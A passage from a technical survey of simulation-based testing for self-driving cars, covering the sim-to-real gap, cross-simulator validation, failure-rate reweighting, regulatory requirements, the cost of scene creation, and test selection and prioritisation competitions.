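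With the camera system, the simulator showed failures at the bend that the real car did not have, probably because the simulated images looked too different from the network's training images. In the unfamiliar room, the simulator missed the real car's failures, apparently because it lacked the visual changes that confused the car.

To find out why the lidar system failed, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then completed all eight runs both in simulation and on the real track. Perception had therefore caused the real failures, and the simulated lidar data was too clean to reproduce them.

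The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one. With the same steering commands, its average turning radius was 0.98 metres in both directions, while the real car's was 1.14 metres to the right and 1.79 to the left. On generated roads with tight left-hand bends, this simulator would overestimate the car's performance. But in these experiments, errors in perception changed the outcome more than errors in movement.

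These results suggest that the 58 per cent agreement found in 2021 may not be a general rate. The simulated result matched the real car's in every run, in half of them or in none, depending on the course and the driving system. The experiment was small, with two indoor tracks and three to eight runs per setting. The researchers acknowledge that their simulator's simple graphics may have exaggerated the gap between simulation and reality.

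Mixed-reality tests had the same number of failures as real-world tests in every setting, but they need a physical car and track, so they can't replace thousands of simulations. The researchers also drew virtual lane markings into the camera images. This might let a car follow a generated road across an empty floor, but they checked only how well the markings lined up.

Physical runs are scarce, so testers have to choose which simulated results to check. Stocco and colleagues found the network's uncertainty useful for making this choice. They measured it by randomly switching off parts of the network and seeing how much its steering varied. If they had repeated only the more uncertain half of the 86 simulated passes, they would have skipped 44 physical tests and still caught 21 of the 25 failures.

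### The same tests in different simulators

A tester without a physical car can at least repeat a failure in a second simulator. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues did this in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), using two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, to test software that warns drivers about pedestrians. A genetic algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, position and direction on a straight road, and produced 400 dangerous scenarios in each simulator. A dangerous scenario counted as unsafe if the software failed to detect the pedestrian.

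Of the 229 scenarios that were unsafe in PreScan, only 78 (34 per cent) were also unsafe in Pro-SiVIC. Of the 236 that were unsafe in Pro-SiVIC, 212 (90 per cent) were also unsafe in PreScan. In 106 of the 151 PreScan failures that did not recur in Pro-SiVIC, the car and the pedestrian no longer came dangerously close. In the other 45, the software detected the pedestrian.

Even in a simple scene with no buildings or other traffic, the simulators moved the pedestrian differently and used different sensor models. The only conclusion about the software that held in both simulators was that it tended to fail when the car drove faster than 72 kilometres per hour. The experiment does not show which simulator was closer to reality.

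*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* compares failures on generated roads across simulators. In one example, a lane-keeping network stayed in its lane on a 70-metre road with three bends in one simulator, but left it in two others. The researchers built a search method called MultiSim, which tests each road in two simulators and favours roads that cause failures in both. They counted a failure as valid only if it also occurred in the other simulators. On average, 47 per cent of the failures found by searching with one simulator were valid, compared with 70 per cent for MultiSim.

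Most of that difference may reflect the number of checks. With three simulators, a failure found in one has to be confirmed in two others, while a failure found in two needs only one more confirmation. If each further simulator independently confirmed 69 per cent of failures, 69 per cent would survive one check and 48 per cent (0.69²) would survive two. MultiSim is still useful because it does one of the checks during the search, so it doesn't spend time evolving new roads from failures that occur in only one simulator.

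Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues found in *Two is Better Than One* (2023) that two general-purpose simulators together predicted failures in a digital twin of a small car better than either did alone. But the digital twin was itself a simulation, and the 2025 experiments show that such a twin can be badly wrong about a real car.

If a failure appears in several simulators, that is good evidence that it does not depend on the quirks of one program. However, all the simulators may leave out the same thing, such as sensor noise. Discarding every failure on which the simulators disagree reduces false alarms but may make the vehicle seem safer than it is, because the one simulator that shows a failure may be right.

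### From generated roads to a failure rate

Even with a perfect simulator, the failure rate on generated roads would differ from the rate on real ones, because the mix of roads is different. Suppose a driving system fails on 20 per cent of sharp bends and on 0.1 per cent of other stretches. If half the generated roads are sharp bends, the tester will measure

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 10.05%

If only 1 per cent of real stretches are sharp bends, the rate there is

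0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.299%

The test result is about 34 times too high, although every simulated drive had the correct outcome.

A tester can correct for this by reweighting. Each generated road receives a weight equal to the share of its category on real roads, divided by the share of that category among the generated roads. A sharp bend has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and any other stretch has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If 1,000 sharp bends produce 200 failures and 1,000 other stretches produce one, the corrected rate is

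(200 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98) / 2,000 = 0.299%

The correction is exact here because the numbers are convenient. In practice, it can break down in several ways.

The estimate may depend on very few failures. In this example, the one failure on an ordinary stretch accounts for a third of it. By chance, 1,000 ordinary stretches would produce no failures 37 per cent of the time, lowering the estimate to 0.2 per cent, and three or more about 8 per cent of the time, raising it to at least 0.5 per cent. Generating mostly sharp bends gives a good estimate of the failure rate there, but the tester also needs many ordinary roads to estimate the overall rate.

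Reweighting also can't restore a category that the generator never produces, because calculating its weight would mean dividing by zero. Suppose roadworks occupy 0.5 per cent of real stretches and the driving system fails on 30 per cent of those stretches. Roadworks would then add 0.15 percentage points to the real failure rate, half as much again as the estimate, even though the tests don't include them.

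Broad categories cause an error that is harder to notice. If the generated sharp bends are tighter than the real ones, the system might fail on only 5 per cent of real sharp bends. The true overall rate would then be about 0.15 per cent, half the corrected figure. Finer categories reduce this problem but soon become too numerous. Five features with five levels each give 3,125 categories, more than the number of roads in this example, and the tester needs to know how common each category is on real roads.

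With a search-based generator, the tester usually doesn't know how likely the search was to produce a given road, so they can't calculate a reliable weight for it.

Finally, reweighting does not correct for the reality gap. When failures are rare, false confidence can matter more than false alarms, because nearly all the results are passes. If the real car would fail on 0.3 per cent of the stretches it passes in simulation, the real failure rate would be about 0.6 per cent instead of 0.3. To rule that out with 95 per cent confidence, a tester would have to physically repeat about 1,000 simulated passes without a failure. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for a full day to set up their equipment and complete around 25 runs. At that rate, 1,000 runs would take the same size of team 40 days.

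### The argument over unrealistic scenes

The main argument for generating unrealistic roads, even though they give poor estimates of failure rates, is that early in development engineers need to find weaknesses and can leave the rates for later. A series of tight alternating bends that no road authority would build may reveal in an hour that the steering responds too late. The same delay would reduce the safety margin on an ordinary road, where it might take months to cause a failure.

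People also misjudge what is realistic. A road in Yosemite Valley has a boulder where its lanes divide, but a tester who had never seen it might well reject a generated road with the same layout.

The argument for realism is that engineers have limited time and may spend it on failures that will never happen. Suppose one fault causes a failure on 60 per cent of roads of a type that makes up one in a million real stretches, and another causes a failure on 0.05 per cent of ordinary stretches. The second fault causes roughly 800 times as many failures on real roads, but a search would probably find the first much sooner. A repair can also do harm. For example, if a generator keeps producing impossible bends, the car may learn to brake before gentle ones.

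In Stocco and colleagues' experiments, artificial blur and fog were crude imitations of real conditions, but the failures they caused were usually at least as severe on the physical car as in simulation. Pixel patterns designed to mislead the network produced worse results in simulation than on the physical car in 16 of 36 settings, and the reverse never happened. Unrealistic disturbances can therefore give useful warnings, but those tailored to a network's weaknesses in simulation are more likely to produce false alarms.

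A reasonable compromise is to let the generator produce strange roads but investigate each failure before repairing anything. The tester can widen the bends step by step until the road meets ordinary design rules. If the car still fails, or still comes close to leaving its lane, the weakness matters on real roads. If the problem disappears as soon as the road is slightly less extreme, the repair can wait. Failures on strange roads should not count towards a failure rate or be the only basis for deciding whether a system is ready for release.

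### What regulators ask of simulation evidence

Regulators accept simulation as part of the case for approving an automated vehicle, provided the manufacturer shows that the simulation is credible. In the European Union, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles. As adopted in 2022, it bases the credibility assessment on five properties of the simulation tools:

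- capability: what the tools can simulate, and the risks of relying on them
- accuracy: how closely they reproduce measured data
- correctness: whether their data and algorithms are sound
- usability: what training users need, and how well the manufacturer manages the tools
- fitness for purpose: whether they suit the driving system and the conditions in which it will operate

In the same year, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules published guidelines with a very similar framework. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, is briefer and requires manufacturers to show that a simulation tool is valid for the scenario concerned and that its results correlate with physical tests. The forum also planned to vote in June 2026 on a general regulation for automated driving systems, so a manufacturer should check the current texts before relying on the 2022 wording.

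The manufacturer has to show that the simulator is accurate enough for the particular claim, not that it is realistic in every respect. The practitioners in *In the Driver's Seat* judge their tools the same way. This is harder for generated scenes because a generator can easily produce scenes outside the range in which anyone has compared the simulator with reality. If the physical tests covered bends with radii of 50 to 200 metres, they offer little support for conclusions about a bend with a 20-metre radius.

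The comparison also has to cover how the driving system behaves, because simulated images that closely resemble photographs do not by themselves establish that the car will pass and fail the same tests on a real road. In Lambertenghi and colleagues' 2026 review, only 61 of the 235 studies reported more than one type of measure, such as both sensor-data similarity and driving behaviour. Repeating a selection of failed, marginal and clearly safe tests with a real car, as Fremont and colleagues did, is more convincing. For a road generator, the selection would also have to include different road layouts.

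## Effort and cost compared with hand-built scenes

Simulated tests are much cheaper than runs with a real car, but they still take work. The cost of a set of generated scenes has six parts: building the generator, making assets such as houses and signs, generating the scenes, checking them, simulating the drives and examining the failures. Hand-built and imported scenes need most of the same work, but it falls in different places:

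| Work | Hand-built | Imported | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the method | Learning an editor | Setting up a converter and learning its faults | Writing the generator, usually the largest cost |
| Assets | Often made for one scene | Often made for one site | Made once for a shared library |
| Making each scene | Hours or days of a person's time | Minutes of computing, then repairs by hand | Seconds or minutes of computing |
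| Checking | The modeller checks while working | A person compares the map with aerial images | A program filters the scenes, and a person looks at a sample |
| Simulating | Same cost per drive | Same cost per drive | Same cost per drive |
| Examining failures | Few failures, mostly in fair scenes | Some failures come from map errors | Many failures, including unfair ones and near-duplicates |

A generator therefore moves work from the individual scene to the preparation before it and the sorting of failures after it.

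### How long scenes take to make

Few people have measured how long it takes to model a road network by hand. Muktadir and colleagues say that JunctionArt can generate a map 5 kilometres square in a few minutes, and that a person would need weeks to make the same map. Their run times support the figure for JunctionArt, but they did not time anyone drawing such a map. JunctionArt's layouts are also mostly random, whereas a person would draw the roads that the test needs.

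Cao does not report how many hours scenes take to build at BMW's simulation centre, but the centre runs about 50 studies a year, or roughly one a week, which leaves no time to model a large road network for each. Simple networks are quick to draw. In the procedural part of the work, Houdini takes time to learn, and every extra program can cause compatibility problems.

Large maps still take time to build with procedural tools. In the 80.lv interview, Hoekstra says that Applied Intuition tries to have a first version of a map within days to a week. He says that making several variations of a scene by hand would be so expensive that it would be impossible. His employer sells the alternative, but his reasoning is sound, since a person has to repeat much of the work for each variation.

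Researchers have better figures for writing scenario scripts, which is a smaller job than modelling a place. *Text2Scenario* (2025) reports that four test engineers took more than 600 seconds per scenario on average, while programs based on language models took about 15 to 130 seconds. Those models are now several generations old, so the human time is the more useful figure. *From Dashcam Videos to Driving Simulations* (2024) reports that a program took 1.5 minutes to turn a crash video into a Scenic script, compared with "several hours" for an experienced engineer. Nobody measured the engineer's time, and the 1.5 minutes applies only to the 32 of 50 videos that the program handled without help.

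The effort of writing a generator is just as poorly documented. Yang and colleagues report that RoadGen's prototype has 354,000 lines of Python and MATLAB code, or about 1,460 lines for each of its 242 templates if the templates made up the whole program. This number is a poor guide to working hours, because all the templates follow the same steps and may repeat much of the same code. They have published the program, so another team can avoid most of the work if RoadGen's eight types of road component suit its tests.

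*Generation of Complex Road Networks Using a Simplified Logical Description* (Becker, Ruß and colleagues, 2020) presents a prototype that turns a short description of roads into an OpenDRIVE file. A person still decides which roads meet, but the program builds the junction. Each quantity appears only once in the description, so changing it requires no corrections elsewhere. For a team that wants twenty versions of one junction, a tool like this is probably a better choice than a generator of whole towns.

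### Repairing imported maps

A map takes little time to download and convert. According to *Digital Twin Tool*, a page of CARLA's documentation, the simulator's import program takes about 10 minutes to build a region 2 kilometres square from OpenStreetMap. Saving the result may take several hours but can run unattended. According to the documentation, the program is experimental and may leave parts of a map without decoration or textures.

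The repairs take up people's time. Thomas, Gedela and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing a Digital Twin of a Physical Testbed*, describe importing about one square kilometre around their test site:

1. The OpenStreetMap data had no elevation, so they added it from a government survey.
2. The survey data moved the map's origin, which caused trouble for the physics engines of other programs, so they had to reset it.
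3. They drove a car with lidar through the site and used the measurements as a guide for placing trees, signs and barriers.
4. They filmed the buildings from a drone and turned the footage into 3D models.
5. They imported the map into CARLA, where they had to import and replace the site-specific models separately.

After this manual work, points on the CARLA map were still an average of 1.08 metres from the nearest point measured at the real site. Misplaced vegetation and missing surface detail may explain much of that distance, so the lanes were not necessarily a metre off. Thomas and colleagues do not report how many hours they spent, but they say the manual work limits their ability to make more maps.

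*Virtual Roads, Smarter Safety* (2025) reports similar problems with missing junction points, disconnected lanes and undefined turning paths, all of which people had to correct in RoadRunner. In *A Workflow for Map Creation in Autonomous Vehicle Simulations* (2025), Islam, Ansari and colleagues produced the 3D model of a university car park automatically but drew its lanes and parking spaces by hand. The automatic conversion turned a domed football hall into a plain rectangular building. They also had to delete the latitude and longitude coordinates from the lane file because these made the lanes stretch to infinity in the driving software.

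The best timing data come from a simpler task, extracting the lane counts and ramps of American freeways for traffic simulation. Miller and Wu (2026) describe a program that does this in *An Open-Source Tool for Reproducible Freeway Network Extraction from OpenStreetMap*. On two test corridors, checking the extracted ramps took about a third of the time needed to enter them by hand. They then processed 359.6 miles of freeway in Orange County, California, and spent about 245 minutes (41 seconds per mile) checking the result against OpenStreetMap and aerial images. They found 20 lane errors and 3 ramp errors, about one error for every 16 miles.

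A tester who needs a lane-level map will probably spend much longer. Miller and Wu's traffic model still works if a ramp joins the freeway a few metres from its true position, but the same error may cause a car in a driving test to steer into a barrier. They say that simulations with detailed geometry often need more manual correction.

A tester can also discard bad imports instead of repairing them. *TRACE* (2026) describes a program that recreates crash sites in CARLA. The program picks five locations on each map, compares the distances between them before and after conversion, and excludes the crash report if the distances have changed. This saves labour but may exclude many of the complicated sites.

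Reconstructing a street from camera recordings takes much longer than generating a scenario on it. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) turns recorded streets into editable 3D scenes and puts one of the recorded vehicles on a collision course with the self-driving car. The scenarios are used to train driving systems, but testing would require the same computing time. Reconstruction takes a median of 59.2 minutes per street, and each scenario then takes about 2.8 minutes. With an average of 3.5 accepted scenarios per street, the total is 19.5 minutes per scenario.

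The figure of 19.5 minutes excludes the computing time spent on rejected scenarios, and including it raises the total to about 22 minutes. Making 20 scenarios on each street instead would lower the 19.5 minutes to just under 6. None of these figures includes the time people spent looking through the images for faults that the automatic checks had missed.

### A break-even example

Since the published figures measure different jobs, a team has to estimate its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the work takes this much of people's time:

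- A hand-built scene takes 8 hours.
- Setting up the conversion of imported maps takes 40 hours, and each scene then needs 3 hours of repairs and checks.
- Writing a generator takes 400 hours, and each scene then needs 6 minutes, or 0.1 hours, of checking.

The generator becomes cheaper than modelling by hand when the hours it saves exceed the hours spent writing it:

n > 400 / (8 − 0.1) = 50.6

Importing scenes becomes cheaper than building them by hand at the 9th scene. The generator becomes cheaper than hand-building at the 51st scene and cheaper than importing at the 125th.

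| Scenes needed | Hand-built | Imported | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 hours | 55 hours | 400.5 hours |
| 50 | 400 hours | 190 hours | 405 hours |
| 500 | 4,000 hours | 1,540 hours | 450 hours |

The break-even point depends mostly on the time spent writing the generator. If that takes 1,600 hours instead of 400, the team needs 203 scenes before the generator takes less time than hand modelling. If the team can adapt a published generator in 40 hours, it needs only 6 scenes.

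Near-duplicate scenes raise the break-even point only slightly. If only one generated scene in ten tests anything new, each new test takes 1 hour of checking instead of 0.1, and the break-even point rises from 51 new tests to 58, assuming that every hand-built scene tests something new. But a generator that cannot make the scenes the team needs will not save effort, no matter how many scenes it produces.

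### When simulation becomes the bottleneck

The example leaves out simulation time. This hardly matters for a few dozen hand-built scenes, because a scene that took 8 hours to make may take a minute to simulate. But when a program can make a road in a second, that minute is nearly all of the time spent on each scene. Even an instantaneous generator would have saved at most one hour of Müller's 34-hour AsFault runs.

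The pattern also holds for more complicated scenarios. The program in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) plans manoeuvres that satisfy a written description, then simulates them. Simulation took the most time in every scenario except one, in which two consecutive lane changes required a long plan.

The driving system being tested also affects how long the tests take. *DriveE2E* (2025) describes a benchmark that runs neural driving systems in CARLA. The fastest took about 30 seconds per scene and the slowest 104. Running 1,000 such scenes ten times each to deal with flaky results would take between three and a half and twelve days on one machine. Hoekstra points out that a company can run the tests on many machines at once. This shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computing.

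Developers also have to do regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after each software change to find out whether it broke something that used to work. They may spend an afternoon generating a thousand scenes and then run them in the simulator every week for years.

### Choosing which tests to run

Earlier self-driving tool competitions asked for programs that generate difficult roads. In 2025, a new contest gave programs existing roads and asked them to choose the ones worth simulating. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* describes cost as the greatest limit on testing with simulators.

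The tests came from SensoDat, which contains 32,580 simulated lane-keeping drives in 36 collections of 47 to 973 tests each. AmbieGen generated 12,496 of the roads, Frenetic 12,135 and FreneticV 7,949. Because SensoDat includes the outcome of each drive, the organisers could score a program's choices without rerunning the simulator.

Each program could learn from 80 per cent of a collection before choosing tests from the remaining 20 per cent. The baseline was a random selector that picked each test with a probability of one half. The table shows averages over the 36 collections. The last column is the product of the first two averages, so it is only approximate.

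| Program | Tests chosen | Share that failed | Simulated seconds per failure | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITS4SDC | 68 | 80% | 65 | 55 |
| DRVN | 14 | 74% | 73 | 10 |
| Graph Selector | 72 | 54% | 116 | 39 |
| DETOUR | 68 | 47% | 124 | 32 |
| CertiFail | 48 | 52% | 129 | 25 |
| Random | 88 | 38% | 156 | 33 |

ITS4SDC was clearly the best selector, finding more than 80 per cent of the roughly 67 failures in a typical collection. The figure of 67 is an estimate that assumes the random selector found about half of all failures. DRVN's choices were nearly as accurate as ITS4SDC's, but it chose so few tests that it missed most of the failures.

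ITS4SDC represents a road as a sequence of short segments, recording each segment's length and its change of direction from the previous one. A neural network reads the sequence forwards and backwards, since a driver adjusts speed to the bends ahead. *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars* reports that overall statistics, such as the number of turns, did not distinguish tests that passed from those that failed, partly because the danger of a bend depends on how fast the car enters it.

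The developers trained the network on 10,000 simulated roads, 3,853 of which had ended in failure. At a minute per drive, simulating that many roads takes about a week. ITS4SDC saves 91 simulated seconds per failure compared with random choice, so a team starting without data would have to find about 6,600 failures before it saved as much time as it spent producing the training data. Teams that have kept the results of earlier tests already have most of the data they need.

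A bigger weakness is that SensoDat's outcomes never change, so the contest measures how well a program recognises roads that are hard for an existing driver. In real regression testing, a recent software change may have broken something on roads that used to be easy. A selector trained on the old version would tend to skip those roads. Setting aside part of the simulation budget, perhaps a fifth, for randomly chosen tests would give the tester a chance to find these new failures.

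### Putting tests in order

In 2026, programs in the contest had to put all the tests in order, with the likely failures first. Ordering is safer than selection because the tester skips tests only if time runs out, and by then has already run the ones ranked most likely to fail.

The main score was the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. For n tests, of which m fail, it is

APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + TF₂ + … + TFₘ) / (n · m) + 1 / (2n)

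TF₁ is the position of the first failing test in the list, TF₂ the position of the second, and so on. The contest counted every failing test as a separate fault, although several may have the same cause.

Suppose two of five tests fail. If they are third and fifth in the list, the score is 1 − (3 + 5)/10 + 1/10 = 0.30. Moving them to the first two places raises it to 1 − (1 + 2)/10 + 1/10 = 0.80, and putting them last lowers it to 0.20. A random order averages 0.50.

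Even a perfect order scores only 0.80 in this example. The highest possible score is 1 − m/(2n), which falls as the share of failing tests rises, so scores from test sets with different failure rates are not comparable.

In *ICST Tool Competition 2026*, Aryan, Starace and colleagues (2026) compared four new programs with a random order and with ITEP4SDC, the only entry in a related contest that year. They drew suites of 10 to 200 tests at random from all of SensoDat. The times are averages in simulated seconds.

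| Program | Suites it could order | APFD | Time to first failure | Time to last failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadFury | 100% | 0.80 | 52 | 3,273 |
| ITEP4SDC | 14.3% | 0.79 | 55 | 3,016 |
| EagleSemble | 14.5% | 0.78 | 46 | 2,053 |
| RTE4SDC | 100% | 0.77 | 48 | 3,804 |
| KSERESNET | 100% | 0.62 | 78 | 5,594 |
| Random | 100% | 0.50 | 146 | 5,781 |

If 38 per cent of the tests failed, as in the random selections of 2025, even a perfect order would score only about 0.81. RoadFury's score would then be close to the maximum, and it would have put nearly every failing test ahead of the passing ones.

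ITEP4SDC and EagleSemble look almost as good only because the table leaves out the suites they could not order. EagleSemble returned a valid order for 521 of 3,600 suites. Aryan, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2026*, report 5,941 successes and 35,659 failures for ITEP4SDC and do not know what caused the failures. Using EagleSemble, with a random order whenever it failed, would give an average score of about 0.54, barely better than chance. EagleSemble's short time to the last failure may also be misleading, because the suites it ordered may have been smaller than the rest.

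The contest also used a version of APFD that replaces positions with simulation time, so longer tests count for more. The printed formula ends in 1/(2m) instead of 1/(2n), which inflates the score when few tests fail. If only the first of five equally long tests fails, the formula gives 1 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.3, although no order should score above 1. RoadFury's 0.83 on this measure is therefore useful only for comparison with the other entries' scores, such as the 0.52 for random order.

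Once trained, RoadFury needed less than half a second to order a suite, so the ordering itself adds almost no time. The time saved depends on when the tester stops. A developer who wants to know whether a change broke anything can stop at the first failure, after 52 seconds instead of 146. Someone who needs every failure saves much less, because they can't know they have found the last one until the whole suite has run.

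Finding failures faster also makes human review the bottleneck. If 380 of 1,000 tests fail and each failure takes ten minutes to review, the review takes about 63 hours, while the simulation takes about 17 hours at one minute per test. Grouping similar failures and discarding unavoidable ones may then save more time than running the tests in a better order.

### Which scenes for which purpose

The cheapest source of scenes depends on the kind of test, because tests differ in how many scenes they need and in what must be accurate in each scene.

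| Purpose | Hand-built | Imported | Rule-based | Search-based | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression test | Good for known accidents | Good for places with past incidents | Good if the finished scenes are saved | Good once a person has confirmed the failures | Saved layouts work, but video models may not repeat a drive |
| Failure hunting | Limited to what the modeller thought of | Useful with varied traffic | A good first pass | Usually the best choice | Useful for unfamiliar traffic, after strict checks |
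| Rate estimate | Unsuitable | Good if the places are a fair sample | Good if the sampling frequencies are known | Unsuitable | Possible if the output matches real frequencies |
| Perception test | Good detail, but few scenes | Good, especially when reconstructed from recordings | Good for varying light and weather | Finds difficult combinations of conditions | The most realistic images, but less exact positions |
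| Regulatory evidence | Good for prescribed manoeuvres | Good, because a real car can repeat the test there | Adds breadth where the simulator has been validated | Shows that the developer looked for weaknesses | Weak until someone has validated the generator |

A team can usually combine approaches. The cheapest combination is often a few carefully made places with many generated scenarios in each. DriveE2E models 15 real intersections and uses them for 800 scenarios, so the cost of each intersection is spread over about 53 tests. Its traffic replays recordings and does not react to the car being tested, but a team could put generated traffic on the same intersections.

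Procedural generation also lets people concentrate on the stretches of road that matter to the test. Santiago-Chaparro, Noyce and Chitturi (2016) recommended this for simulators with human drivers in *Automated Road Segment Creation Process*. Their scripts generate the warm-up road and the stretches between experimental areas, which took a long time to model by hand but added little to the results. This leaves researchers more time for the intersections and other complicated places where they measure behaviour. For an automated car, a person could model a difficult motorway exit and use a program to generate the kilometres before it, varying the length of the straight so that the car arrives at different speeds.

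For lane keeping, a team might begin with a published road generator and a few hundred random roads to measure how often the car fails on ordinary bends. It can then search for the worst roads. After a person removes the unfair and repeated failures, perhaps twenty remain, which the team saves as scenes and runs after every software change. On nights when there isn't time to run the larger random set in full, a program like RoadFury can prioritize the roads.
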